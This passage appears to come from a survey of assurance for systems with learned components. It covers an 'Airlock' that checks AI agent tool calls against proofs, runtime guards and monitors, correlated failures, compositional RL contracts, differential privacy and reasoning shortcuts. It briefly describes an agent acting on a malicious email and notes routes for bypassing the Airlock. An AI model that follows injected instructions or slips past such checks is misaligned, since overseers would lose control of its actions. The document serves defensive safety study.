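The agent must also prove that D allows at least one s′ for each such s. Otherwise the first statement would be trivially true of calls whose effects nobody had described. The full version also allows for changes that occur while the agent searches for a proof.

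If the agent has already committed 900 euros, it can prove that a booking capped at 1,100 euros stays within the budget, but can't prove this for one capped at 1,200. In a sample session, the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address in a malicious email. Both calls fail because they require proofs of false statements, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the attack.

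Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agreement holds at every instant, whatever agent makes the requests. They assume nothing about how the agent reasons, but they do require it to run in isolation, since an agent with its own email account or bank card could bypass the Airlock.

### What the tools and outside services must do

The guarantee depends on the descriptions of the tools. Writing and checking new descriptions for every agreement would take a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues package them in reusable capability modules. A module contains tools, the records they keep, and a statement of what those records mean in the world. It also describes what can happen while none of its tools is running. The module's author has to show that the descriptions cover every change that can happen to the records, and that the records remain true.

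Two modules are compatible if running them together never changes either one in a way that its own description rules out. Their proofs then carry over to the combined tools. For example, a merchant might collect an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel. This is harmless if the payment module's description allows for late charges while the module is idle. But if the booking tool can take a deposit from the same account, and the payment module's proofs assume that only its own tools can order payments, somebody has to revise the payment module or analyse the two modules together.

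Adding new records requires further checks, even if the existing tools never touch those records. For example, if an entry in a list of purchases means "the hotel is holding a room", a cancellation makes it false, although the entry hasn't changed. The entry would stay true if it meant only "the hotel issued a confirmation".

Proofs about the tools can't establish how banks and hotels will behave. The payment module keeps the credentials and records every instruction before sending it, so its records include every payment the agent has ordered. But the family's spending stays within 2,000 euros only if the payment provider also rejects unauthorised instructions and never charges more than an instruction allows. The module can also authenticate a booking confirmation, but this doesn't show that the hotel will honour it. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend recording, for each of these conditions,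 who is responsible for it and what evidence supports it.

The agreement may also fail to express what the parties want. For example, an agreement that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, would allow a useless trip. The hotel ratings come from an AI model with a fixed prompt, and the agreement treats its answers as correct. The proof therefore guarantees only that the recorded rating is at least 7, not that the hotel is good.

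The family also has no guarantee of getting a trip. If the agent can't find a proof in time, the call doesn't run. If the agent hasn't finished after 30 days, the Airlock ends the agreement and refunds the 300 euros it was holding as the agency's fee. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents can find the proofs, or what resources that takes. They say any evaluation should report completed tasks as well as violations, so that a system can't look successful by rejecting everything.

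### Guards that need to see

The TaxiNet monitor and the Airlock both use a strategy that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for learned parts in general. Bloomfield and Rushby place designs on a spectrum by how much the safety case relies on the learned parts. At one end, the case depends on careful training and testing of those parts. At the other, it doesn't rely on them and depends instead on simpler parts, called guards, that check what the learned parts do and intervene when necessary. They focus on designs near this end.

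A guard is easiest to build when it can use conventional sensors. One example is an AI-controlled drone that must stay within a fixed region of airspace. An ordinary navigation system checks the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if the drone reaches the boundary. The engineers don't need to know how the AI flies the drone. Because this guard measures position, a gust of wind won't mislead it, though one could mislead the TaxiNet monitor.

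Self-driving cars are much harder to guard. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, given a model of the objects nearby, but building a good model usually takes learned perception. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same model will too. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her, including from vehicle to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would probably also have failed.

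A guard can use simpler perception instead, as some automatic emergency brakes do. But those brakes target forward collisions, which are only one hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which current emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Simple guards can also intervene too often. One that can't recognise a cardboard box will brake hard for it, and the main system may have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the guard. Engineers therefore have to choose between a guard they can assure and one that performs better.

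Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several layers. One learned system drives the car. A second learned system, with its own perception, steers the car away from situations that look dangerous. A simple emergency guard is the last resort, and only this guard needs strong assurance. Weaker evidence is enough for the second system because its job is to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate. It helps less if the two learned systems tend to make the same mistakes.

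Another suggestion is to have several emergency guards, each designed for particular conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras that look further ahead might suit motorways. An assured detector would have to choose the right guard. Sometimes engineers can avoid the problem by changing the task. For instance, a shuttle bus that has a track to itself doesn't need sophisticated learned perception.

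### The price of not understanding the part

With a guard, premise 4 requires engineers to show that the guard meets its specification, but no longer that the learned part meets its own. They also rely more on premise 5, because the guard's assumptions about wind, payment providers or road users must hold in practice.

This exchange is worthwhile when trusted equipment can detect that an action would break a rule, and a safe alternative is always available. Airspace boundaries, spending limits and lists of approved recipients are easy to check. A rule such as "stop for pedestrians" is harder to check because the equipment has to recognise pedestrians. A safe alternative can also be hard to find. Refusing a payment is usually harmless, but a car that stops suddenly may block an ambulance. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered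 with emergency responders.

The main drawback is that a system may become less useful while still meeting its guarantee. An aircraft that never moves satisfies both taxiway limits, and an agent whose calls all fail never exceeds its budget. A developer who offers such a guarantee should therefore also report how often the system finishes its task.

Showing that the guard rarely intervenes takes much less testing than showing that an unguarded system is safe. By the 3/p rule, about 3,000 runs without an intervention would show with 95% confidence that the guard intervenes in fewer than one run in a thousand. If interventions are safe, a guard that intervenes more often than estimated causes more delays but no more accidents. Improving the learned part then makes the system more useful, while its safety still depends on the guard.

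## How probabilities of failure combine

Engineers usually have only a measured failure rate for a learned component, such as "misses at most one person in 1,000". Premise 3 then requires that the failure rate of the whole can be derived from the rates of the parts. One rule for combining rates holds for any parts, but the rules that could give the largest gains in safety depend on how the parts' failures are related, which is much harder to find out.

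### Parts in series and redundant parts

Suppose the warehouse cart works only if its detector, speed governor and brakes all work, and each fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the three chances, so the cart fails at most 3 times in 1,000. This rule, called the union bound, holds even if the failures aren't independent, because failures that coincide only reduce the chance that at least one part fails.

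Now suppose the cart has two detectors and stops if either reports a person. It fails only if both miss the same person, so its probability of failure depends on how often their misses coincide.

| Each part fails once in 1,000 uses | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts in series | 3 in 1,000 | 2.997 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
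| Two redundant parts | Never | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Assuming that parts fail independently barely improves on the union bound when the parts are in series. When they are redundant, the same assumption can understate the risk by a factor of 1,000 if it is wrong.

The union bound is safe but requires a lot of testing. If a system has 20 parts in series and may fail once in 1,000 uses, each part may fail only once in 20,000. By the 3/p rule, showing this takes about 60,000 clean trials per part, or 1.2 million in all, while 3,000 clean trials of the whole system would support the same claim. Dividing a statistical guarantee among parts therefore saves effort only if the parts are much easier to test than the whole, or if engineers reuse them in many systems.

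Redundancy does not reduce the testing needed, even though two mediocre parts might make one excellent pair. The chance that both parts fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has. To show that this second chance is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 failures of the first part. If the first part fails about once in 1,000 uses, collecting those failures takes about three million uses. Testing the pair directly takes just as long. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that matter for aircraft.

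### Do separately built parts fail independently?

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption at failure rates high enough to measure in an experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th version that they trusted.

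Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) estimates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight versions failed. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from the University of California, Irvine, also failed on all of them. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

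Some of the shared mistakes were simple. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed this on a poor grasp of geometry and thought that none of the shared faults they had examined came from the specification. They concluded only that redundancy may achieve less than calculations based on independence predict, not that it is useless.

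Eckhardt and Lee had given a general explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and people who work separately still find the same ones hard. Suppose 1% of the cart's images are foggy, and each of two detectors misses 10% of the people in foggy images and nobody in the rest. Each then misses one person in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within the foggy images, both miss the same person with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. This is 100 times the one-in-a-million rate expected if their misses were independent across all images.

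In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. They traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, although Knight and Leveson had considered the same specification sound.

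Redundancy still helped. Single versions failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times, about a third as often. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. The usual calculation, which assumes that versions fail independently, would have predicted less than one failure per group on average at these rates, a reduction of several hundredfold.

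Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for which company made each model.

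These figures measure whether models give the same wrong answer, which is different from how often they are wrong together. Both matter for safety. A system that raises an alarm when two models disagree can tolerate simultaneous errors if the answers differ, but it gives no warning when both models choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared errors as correct. A developer who uses one language model to check another has the same problem.

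More recent measurements also find that models' errors are correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the three models have equally large errors, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with two-thirds if their errors were independent.

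Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the original 27 programs and expected minor changes in the development environment to have little effect on correlated failures. Hardware engineers look for causes that would disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them. Knight and Leveson suggested that software needs something similar. For the cart, pairing a camera with a pressure-sensitive bumper would probably reduce correlated failures more than training a second network on the same photographs, because fog doesn't affect a bumper.

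### Calculating risk without assuming independence

When engineers don't know how failures are related, they can calculate the worst case. For two events with probabilities p and q, the chance that both happen is at most the smaller of p and q, and the chance that at least one happens is at most p + q. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an agent's actions while the agent is running.

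In their example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, merges the result with file B and emails the merged file to an outside company. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak through A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total chance of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

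In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, so A leaks with probability 0.1, and B is never sensitive when A leaks, so the total risk is 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop this email if it used the worst-case risk, but would let it through if it calculated the risk assuming independence.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose the agent runs the same redaction tool, which fails with probability p, on the same file twice. If the tool misses a phone number the first time, it will miss it again, so the probability that both runs fail is still p, not the p² that independence would give.

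An exact calculation must consider every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method that tracks only pairs of facts, and they prove that it never underestimates the worst-case risk. On a set of command-line tasks with a risk limit of 20%, a monitor using this method blocked every action whose worst-case risk was too high and no others. A monitor that assumed independence blocked only 60% of those actions. These results show that the calculation is accurate, but not how many real leaks it would prevent, because the researchers generated the input probabilities at random and judged both monitors against the calculated worst case.

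Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If sensitive files tend to occur together, the chance that at least one file is sensitive is lower than independence implies. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues specified that all the input files were positively correlated, about 39% of the actions that the independence-based monitor blocked were within the limit.

The method has two serious limits. It assumes that an attacker can't change how often the tools fail, which is a strong assumption when the attacker may have written the file the tool is reading. Its bound can also rise towards 1 over a long run. For 1,000 steps that each carry a risk of one in 1,000, the union bound is 1, which rules nothing out. An agent that works for days would need much smaller risks per step, or some information about how its failures are related.

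### When one part changes another's inputs

The examples so far treat each part's failure rate as fixed. But a measured rate is an average over the inputs the part received during testing, and those inputs often come from another part. If engineers replace a camera's image processor, the detector that uses its output receives different images, and the detector's measured failure rate may no longer apply.

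The effect has a simple limit. The total variation distance between two input distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The detector receives an image on which it fails" is such an event. Therefore:

> new error ≤ old error + total variation distance between the input distributions.

Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 with the old image processor. The new processor produces images with the same distribution as before 98% of the time, and unfamiliar, overexposed images the other 2%. The distance between the old and new image distributions is at most 0.02, so the new error rate is at most 0.021. If the detector fails on every overexposed image, the actual rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02, or just under 0.021. Changing one image in 50 can therefore raise the error rate of an unchanged detector to about 21 times its old value.

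However, this bound is often too loose to be useful. If the new processor adds a faint but recognisable pattern to every image, the distance is 1, because no image had the pattern before and every image has it now. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%, even if the detector ignores the pattern. The distance is also hard to estimate for photographs.

A guarantee that holds for every input in a given set avoids this problem, because it still holds when an upstream part changes how often each of those inputs occurs. Engineers can rarely get such a guarantee for a network that processes images, but they can move towards it by measuring failure rates separately in different situations, as Watson and colleagues did for TaxiNet on bright and dark images.

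### Averages can hide dangerous situations

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe a method for doing this. They divide a system's operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or clear daytime, and keep a separate estimate of the component's reliability for each. They tested it on an object detector and 10,000 images from a large collection of driving scenes. For people, the results included these:

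| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure is precise, but it is a poor guide to detection in fog at dawn or dusk, which accounts for only 22 of nearly 25,000 people. It also depends on the mix of conditions. In a port where a quarter of the people appear in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, these rates imply that the detector would find about 55% of them. This calculation requires separate estimates for each situation, because the overall average can't be reweighted for a new place.

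But they need far more data. With 5 detections out of 22, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 45%. For trucks in fog at night, Herd and colleagues had a single example, which the detector missed. Their method estimates a detection rate of 33% for this situation, but nearly all of that figure comes from their starting assumption. They record high uncertainty beside the estimate, so an engineer can see that the situation needs more testing.

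Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain and darkness, combine into 1,024 situations. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 in each would take about three million failure-free trials in total. The component must also be equally reliable throughout each situation, and the system must be able to tell which situation it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic.

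CUBICS so far covers one component at a time. Herd and colleagues suggest that a planner's contract could use the perception system's estimates as evidence for its assumptions, but they leave combining contracts to future work. Separate estimates for conditions such as fog would be valuable here, because components are more likely to fail together in fog than you would expect from an average over all conditions.

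### When a system's errors affect its own inputs

In a closed loop, a component can change its own future inputs. Suppose a cart learns to follow a route by copying a human driver. At positions the driver visited, it makes a wrong move with probability 0.001 per step. After one wrong move, it may reach a position the driver never visited, where it has no training examples to follow and may keep making mistakes.

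Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. The bound on shifted inputs gives the main idea. Let ε be the error rate on the driver's positions. By step t, the chance that the cart has already made a mistake is at most (t − 1)ε, so its distribution of positions differs from the driver's by at most that much. Its chance of an error at step t is therefore at most ε + (t − 1)ε = tε. Adding these up over T steps gives an expected number of errors of at most

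ε × T(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is about 5 errors per run. If mistakes didn't affect later positions, the expected number would be 0.1.

In a follow-up paper, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) reduced this growth by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, and training on the answers. With this method, the expected loss grows only in proportion to T if a good policy can recover from a mistake with limited further loss.

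Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. They measured how far the learner's whole runs differ from the expert's, instead of averaging its errors over steps. If the chance of any deviation during a run of T steps is δ, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the extra loss is at most δT. For a deterministic expert and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given δ need not grow with T. This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result, which starts from an error rate per step.

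Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous. A cart that chooses between left and right can match the driver exactly, but one that sets a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the expert is smooth and the controlled system is stable. This happens because the learner's own small errors can make the feedback loop unstable. If each step multiplies an error by 1.2, an error of 1 millimetre becomes about 9 metres after 50 steps. The result covers smooth, deterministic learners that see only the expert's data. More varied demonstrations or less conventional policies can avoid this growth.

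So engineers can infer little about a closed loop from a low error rate per step unless they also know how the system responds to errors. They can analyse stability, as in the example of two carts carrying a beam, or divide a long task into stages that each work from any state in which the previous stage might end.

### Combining trained skills in a labyrinth

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) take the second approach in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In their main task, the system must cross a simulated labyrinth from one corner to another with a probability of at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the run. The researchers train a separate network, called a subsystem, for each of 12 subtasks, most of which involve crossing one room.

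Each subsystem has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. Its specification requires that, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p. Two subsystems can run in sequence if every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second.

The researchers then build a small model of the labyrinth. Running a subsystem in this model leads to the next junction with probability p and to failure with probability 1 − p, and everything else about the room disappears. Their theorem connects this model to the real task:

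If every subsystem succeeds with probability at least p from each of its entry states, the real system reaches the goal at least as often as the small model predicts.

Suppose a system runs two subsystems in sequence. The first succeeds with probability at least p₁. When it succeeds, it ends in an entry state of the second, which succeeds from any entry state with probability at least p₂. Together they succeed with probability at least p₁ × p₂. The proof doesn't assume that the two successes are independent, although the formula is the same as the one for independent events. The second guarantee holds from every entry state, regardless of how the first subsystem reached it.

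The small model also determines the success rate each subsystem needs. The software first planned the shortest route, through the lava rooms, using four subsystems. Two needed a success rate of about 0.97 and the other two nearly 1. But each action in this labyrinth has a 10% chance of going wrong, and the subsystem for one lava room had only reached 0.88 at its training limit, so the route could not reach 0.95 overall, however good the other three were. The software updated the model and switched to a longer route without lava, whose five subsystems each needed about 0.99, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951. After further training, the estimated overall success rate rose above 0.95.

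The method also worked when the networks received only camera-like images of their immediate surroundings, and in a version with a rolling ball and simulated physics. It took fewer than two million training steps in the original labyrinth, compared with about 30 million for a single network trained on the whole task. Neary and colleagues say this comparison is unfair, because they gave their system the start and end of each subtask in advance.

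Another experiment used four labyrinths made from the same six kinds of room. By the fourth, the software could build a route entirely from subsystems it had already trained. It predicted, without taking any steps in the new labyrinth, that this route would meet the 0.95 requirement. This is the clearest example so far of what Russell wants from composition.

The weakness is in the estimates used with the theorem, which requires a lower bound on the probability of success from every entry state. The researchers instead estimated an average from 300 runs that started in random entry states. Suppose a room has ten entry states, and its subsystem always succeeds from nine of them but only half the time from the tenth. The average success rate is 0.95, but if the previous subsystem always ends in the tenth state, the real rate is 0.5.

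Even for averages, 300 runs are rather few. If a subsystem succeeds in all 300, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most 1% of the time. But for five such claims, the union bound guarantees only 75% confidence that all are right. To have 95% confidence in all five, we need 99% confidence in each, and 300 runs without a failure then show only that the failure rate is at most about 1.5%. With five subsystems, that bound guarantees a success rate of about 0.93 for the whole system, below the required 0.95. The complete system's measured success closely matched the model's predictions, so the estimates were good enough for planning, but not for certifying the system.

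### Contracts for teams of learning agents

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, November 2026) extends the idea to several agents with different abilities. In one example, a knight, a king and a rook move around a maze as they would in chess. They must press coloured plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne, and some gates open only while two pieces stand on different plates.

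A contract here covers one or more events, such as pressing the blue plate for the second time. It gives each event a time limit and a required probability of success, and specifies how the team chooses what to do next. It also includes a small state machine that tracks whether each event is still to come, due now or no longer needed. Any agent that can meet the contract may take it on. If two components satisfy their contracts and no agent has to be in two places at once, the combined component satisfies the combined contract.

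During training, the king almost always failed to press the first yellow plate, with a success rate of 0.01. The software switched the team to another route through the maze and later gave some of the king's tasks to the knight. Every agent in the final plan had an estimated success rate of at least 0.98. On three other cooperative tasks, with five training runs each, the final teams succeeded in every evaluation.

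The rule for combining contracts is easy to prove because only one event is in progress at a time and Klukas and Neary assume that idle agents don't interfere. In their maze, pieces can share a square, so a waiting rook never blocks the king, but a cart parked in a warehouse aisle would block other carts. Klukas and Neary want to relax this assumption in future work and let agents work at the same time. They also point out that their estimated success rates are not certified lower bounds, which would require bounds that hold across all entry states.

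### A guarantee designed to add up

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, shows how much easier composition becomes when researchers design the guarantee for it. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, such as one patient's file. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

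P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

If ε and δ are small, every result is almost as likely without the patient's file as with it, so nobody can learn much from the result about whether the file was there.

The basic composition rule is addition. If one step is (ε₁, δ₁)-private and the next is (ε₂, δ₂)-private, publishing both results is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private. The second step may depend on the result of the first because, as in the labyrinth, each step's guarantee holds whatever happened before. A hundred steps with ε = 0.01 therefore have a total ε of at most 1.

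Training a network can take many thousands of steps, for which simple addition is too pessimistic. With 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01, it gives a total of 100, and e¹⁰⁰ is so large that the guarantee is worthless. But the privacy losses at different steps are partly random and tend to cancel out. A sharper rule for k steps, each with δ = 0, gives a total of

ε × √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

in exchange for a small extra failure probability δ′. With δ′ set to one in a million, the same 10,000 steps have a total ε of about 6.3.

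*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) applies this to neural networks. At each training step, the method calculates how each example would change the network's parameters and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes and adds enough random noise to hide the effect of any single example. The privacy proof depends on the size limit, the noise, the number of steps and how the method samples examples, but not on what the network has learned, so it covers even a network that nobody understands. It also covers any later use of the network that doesn't go back to the training data.

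Google used a method of this kind to train VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters. The stated guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens in the training data. Ignoring the tiny δ, adding or removing one sequence can make any result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular sequence was in the data could become at most about 88% sure.

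The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, but a person's details may appear in many of them. For ten sequences together, ε rises to 20, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of nearly 500 million. The noise also makes the model less capable. Google said VaultGemma was about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

This kind of privacy suits composition unusually well. Its definition compares two datasets and doesn't depend on what the data are about, so nobody has to define what counts as a person in a photograph. The designers also control the noise and can add more until the total privacy loss is acceptable. An engineer who wants the cart's detector to miss fewer people has no equivalent setting.

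## Whether learned parts keep their assigned meaning

Premise 4 requires each deployed part to meet its statement and to keep meeting it after further training. If training rewards only the behaviour of the whole car, the output of a module its designer calls a "pedestrian detector" need not track pedestrians. The car can pass every test even if that output represents something else.

### Right decisions from the wrong concepts

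Researchers have studied this problem mainly in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a trained network with written rules. The network, called a concept extractor, turns an image into concepts such as "pedestrian", and the rules turn the concepts into a decision. These systems are close to Russell's proposal, because the rules have a known meaning and the decision follows from them. But labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers usually train the network on the final decisions alone.

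Suppose a car's rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that reports pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians still makes the car stop when it should. Training can't correct the mistake, because the network already gets every "stop" and "go" right. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses such solutions, called reasoning shortcuts.

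The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to run a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. If there is a pedestrian and no red light, the network outputs "red light, no pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on.

A proof would not catch this. A verifier could correctly prove that the ambulance always stops when the variable "pedestrian" is true, even though that variable actually tracks red lights. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of research on shortcuts, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) warn of this problem for any verification that uses a trained concept extractor to define the property. They add that shortcuts are harmless if people only need correct decisions under the original rule. Shortcuts do harm when people reuse a part, explain a decision by its concepts, or prove something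 about those concepts, which are the main reasons for building a system from understood parts.

### Counting the unintended solutions

Write g for the true concepts in an image, α(g) for the concepts the network reports, and β for the rules that turn concepts into a decision. In the simplest case, where the report depends only on the true concepts, α is a reasoning shortcut if the network can learn it, it sometimes differs from g, and

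β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Suppose a network reads two bits from an image, and a rule outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The pairs 00 and 11 both give 0, and 01 and 10 both give 1. For each of the four pairs, the network can report either of two pairs without changing the output, so 2⁴ = 16 maps from actual to reported pairs fit the data perfectly. All but the intended map are shortcuts. If the same network has to read each bit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to flip every bit.

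The car's rule does worse. Three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light mean "stop", and the network can report any of these three in place of another, which gives 3³ = 27 maps. Training on the ambulance's rule as well would reduce these to four, provided the data cover every combination both in and out of emergencies. The network would then have to tell pedestrians from red lights. It could still misreport the light when a pedestrian is present, because neither rule depends on the light in that case.

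If M different combinations of concepts lead to the same decision, that decision multiplies the number of maps by M^M. For example, in a task that asks for the sum of two handwritten digits, ten pairs add up to 9. If the network reads both digits together, that one answer multiplies the number of maps by 10^10, or ten billion.

More varied data sometimes helps. Suppose a network reads digits one at a time and is trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data leaves only the correct reading, because the first new sum determines how 5 must be read, and the other digits follow. But the two-bit example already included every possible input, so more data of the same kind could not remove its shortcuts.

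Written rules let a designer look for shortcuts before training, because the number of shortcuts depends only on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, and any limits on what the network can learn. However, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every task. Finding the smallest repair is also computationally hard. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts instead.

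### How often networks take them

A network won't necessarily learn a shortcut just because one exists. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system to say whether three bits contained an odd number of ones, using all eight possible inputs. They collected 30 nearly perfect systems of each kind, and all 90 had learned shortcuts. On sums of two digits, again with every combination in the data, between 83% and 100% of the systems had learned them. When the systems had to process each bit or digit separately, none learned shortcuts.

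Separate processing was not enough to preserve the digits' assigned meanings when the data were incomplete. In another test, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, either two even digits or two odd ones, which let even and odd digits exchange roles. Performance was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a system's reports that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums, depending on the kind of system, but below 1 on the digits.

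The most realistic test used frames from real driving, with 21 concepts and four possible actions:

| Training method | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions and labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concepts alone, then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Labelled concepts plus extra unnamed ones | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Labelling the concepts raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3. Training the concept extractor separately and then freezing it lowered the action score by nearly 7 points and gave no better concepts. Designers can therefore impose meaning with a moderate loss of performance, but a concept score of 60 is still far too low for a proof that relies on the concepts. Some of the labels were also poor. In many frames where the car should turn left, the concepts needed to justify the turn were marked as absent,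 and the systems learned to predict that they were absent.

The system in the last row almost avoids the loss in performance. It learns unnamed concepts in addition to the named ones, and it combines them all with a weighted sum instead of the traffic rules. So nothing guarantees that its actions obey those rules, and a proof that mentions only the named concepts would leave out some of what determines the action.

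### What the remedies cost

Most remedies remove some shortcuts, but each needs something that designers may not have:

| Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Expensive, and excluding every shortcut can require labels for every combination |
| Train on several tasks | Needs decisions labelled for each task, and a second task that separates the confused concepts |
| Add rules, such as "never red and green at once" | Needs an expert, and is impossible for tasks like addition, whose rules are fixed |
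| Process each object separately | Needs a reliable way to find the objects first |
| Anchor each concept to a few labelled examples | Works only if images of a concept look alike to the network |
| Require the network to reconstruct the image | Stops it merging two concepts but not swapping them, and is hard for street scenes |

Training on several tasks together can be very effective at making learned parts keep their assigned meaning. On a small set of digit pairs, all three kinds of system scored 0 for the digits when they learned only sums, but at least 98 when they learned both sums and products.

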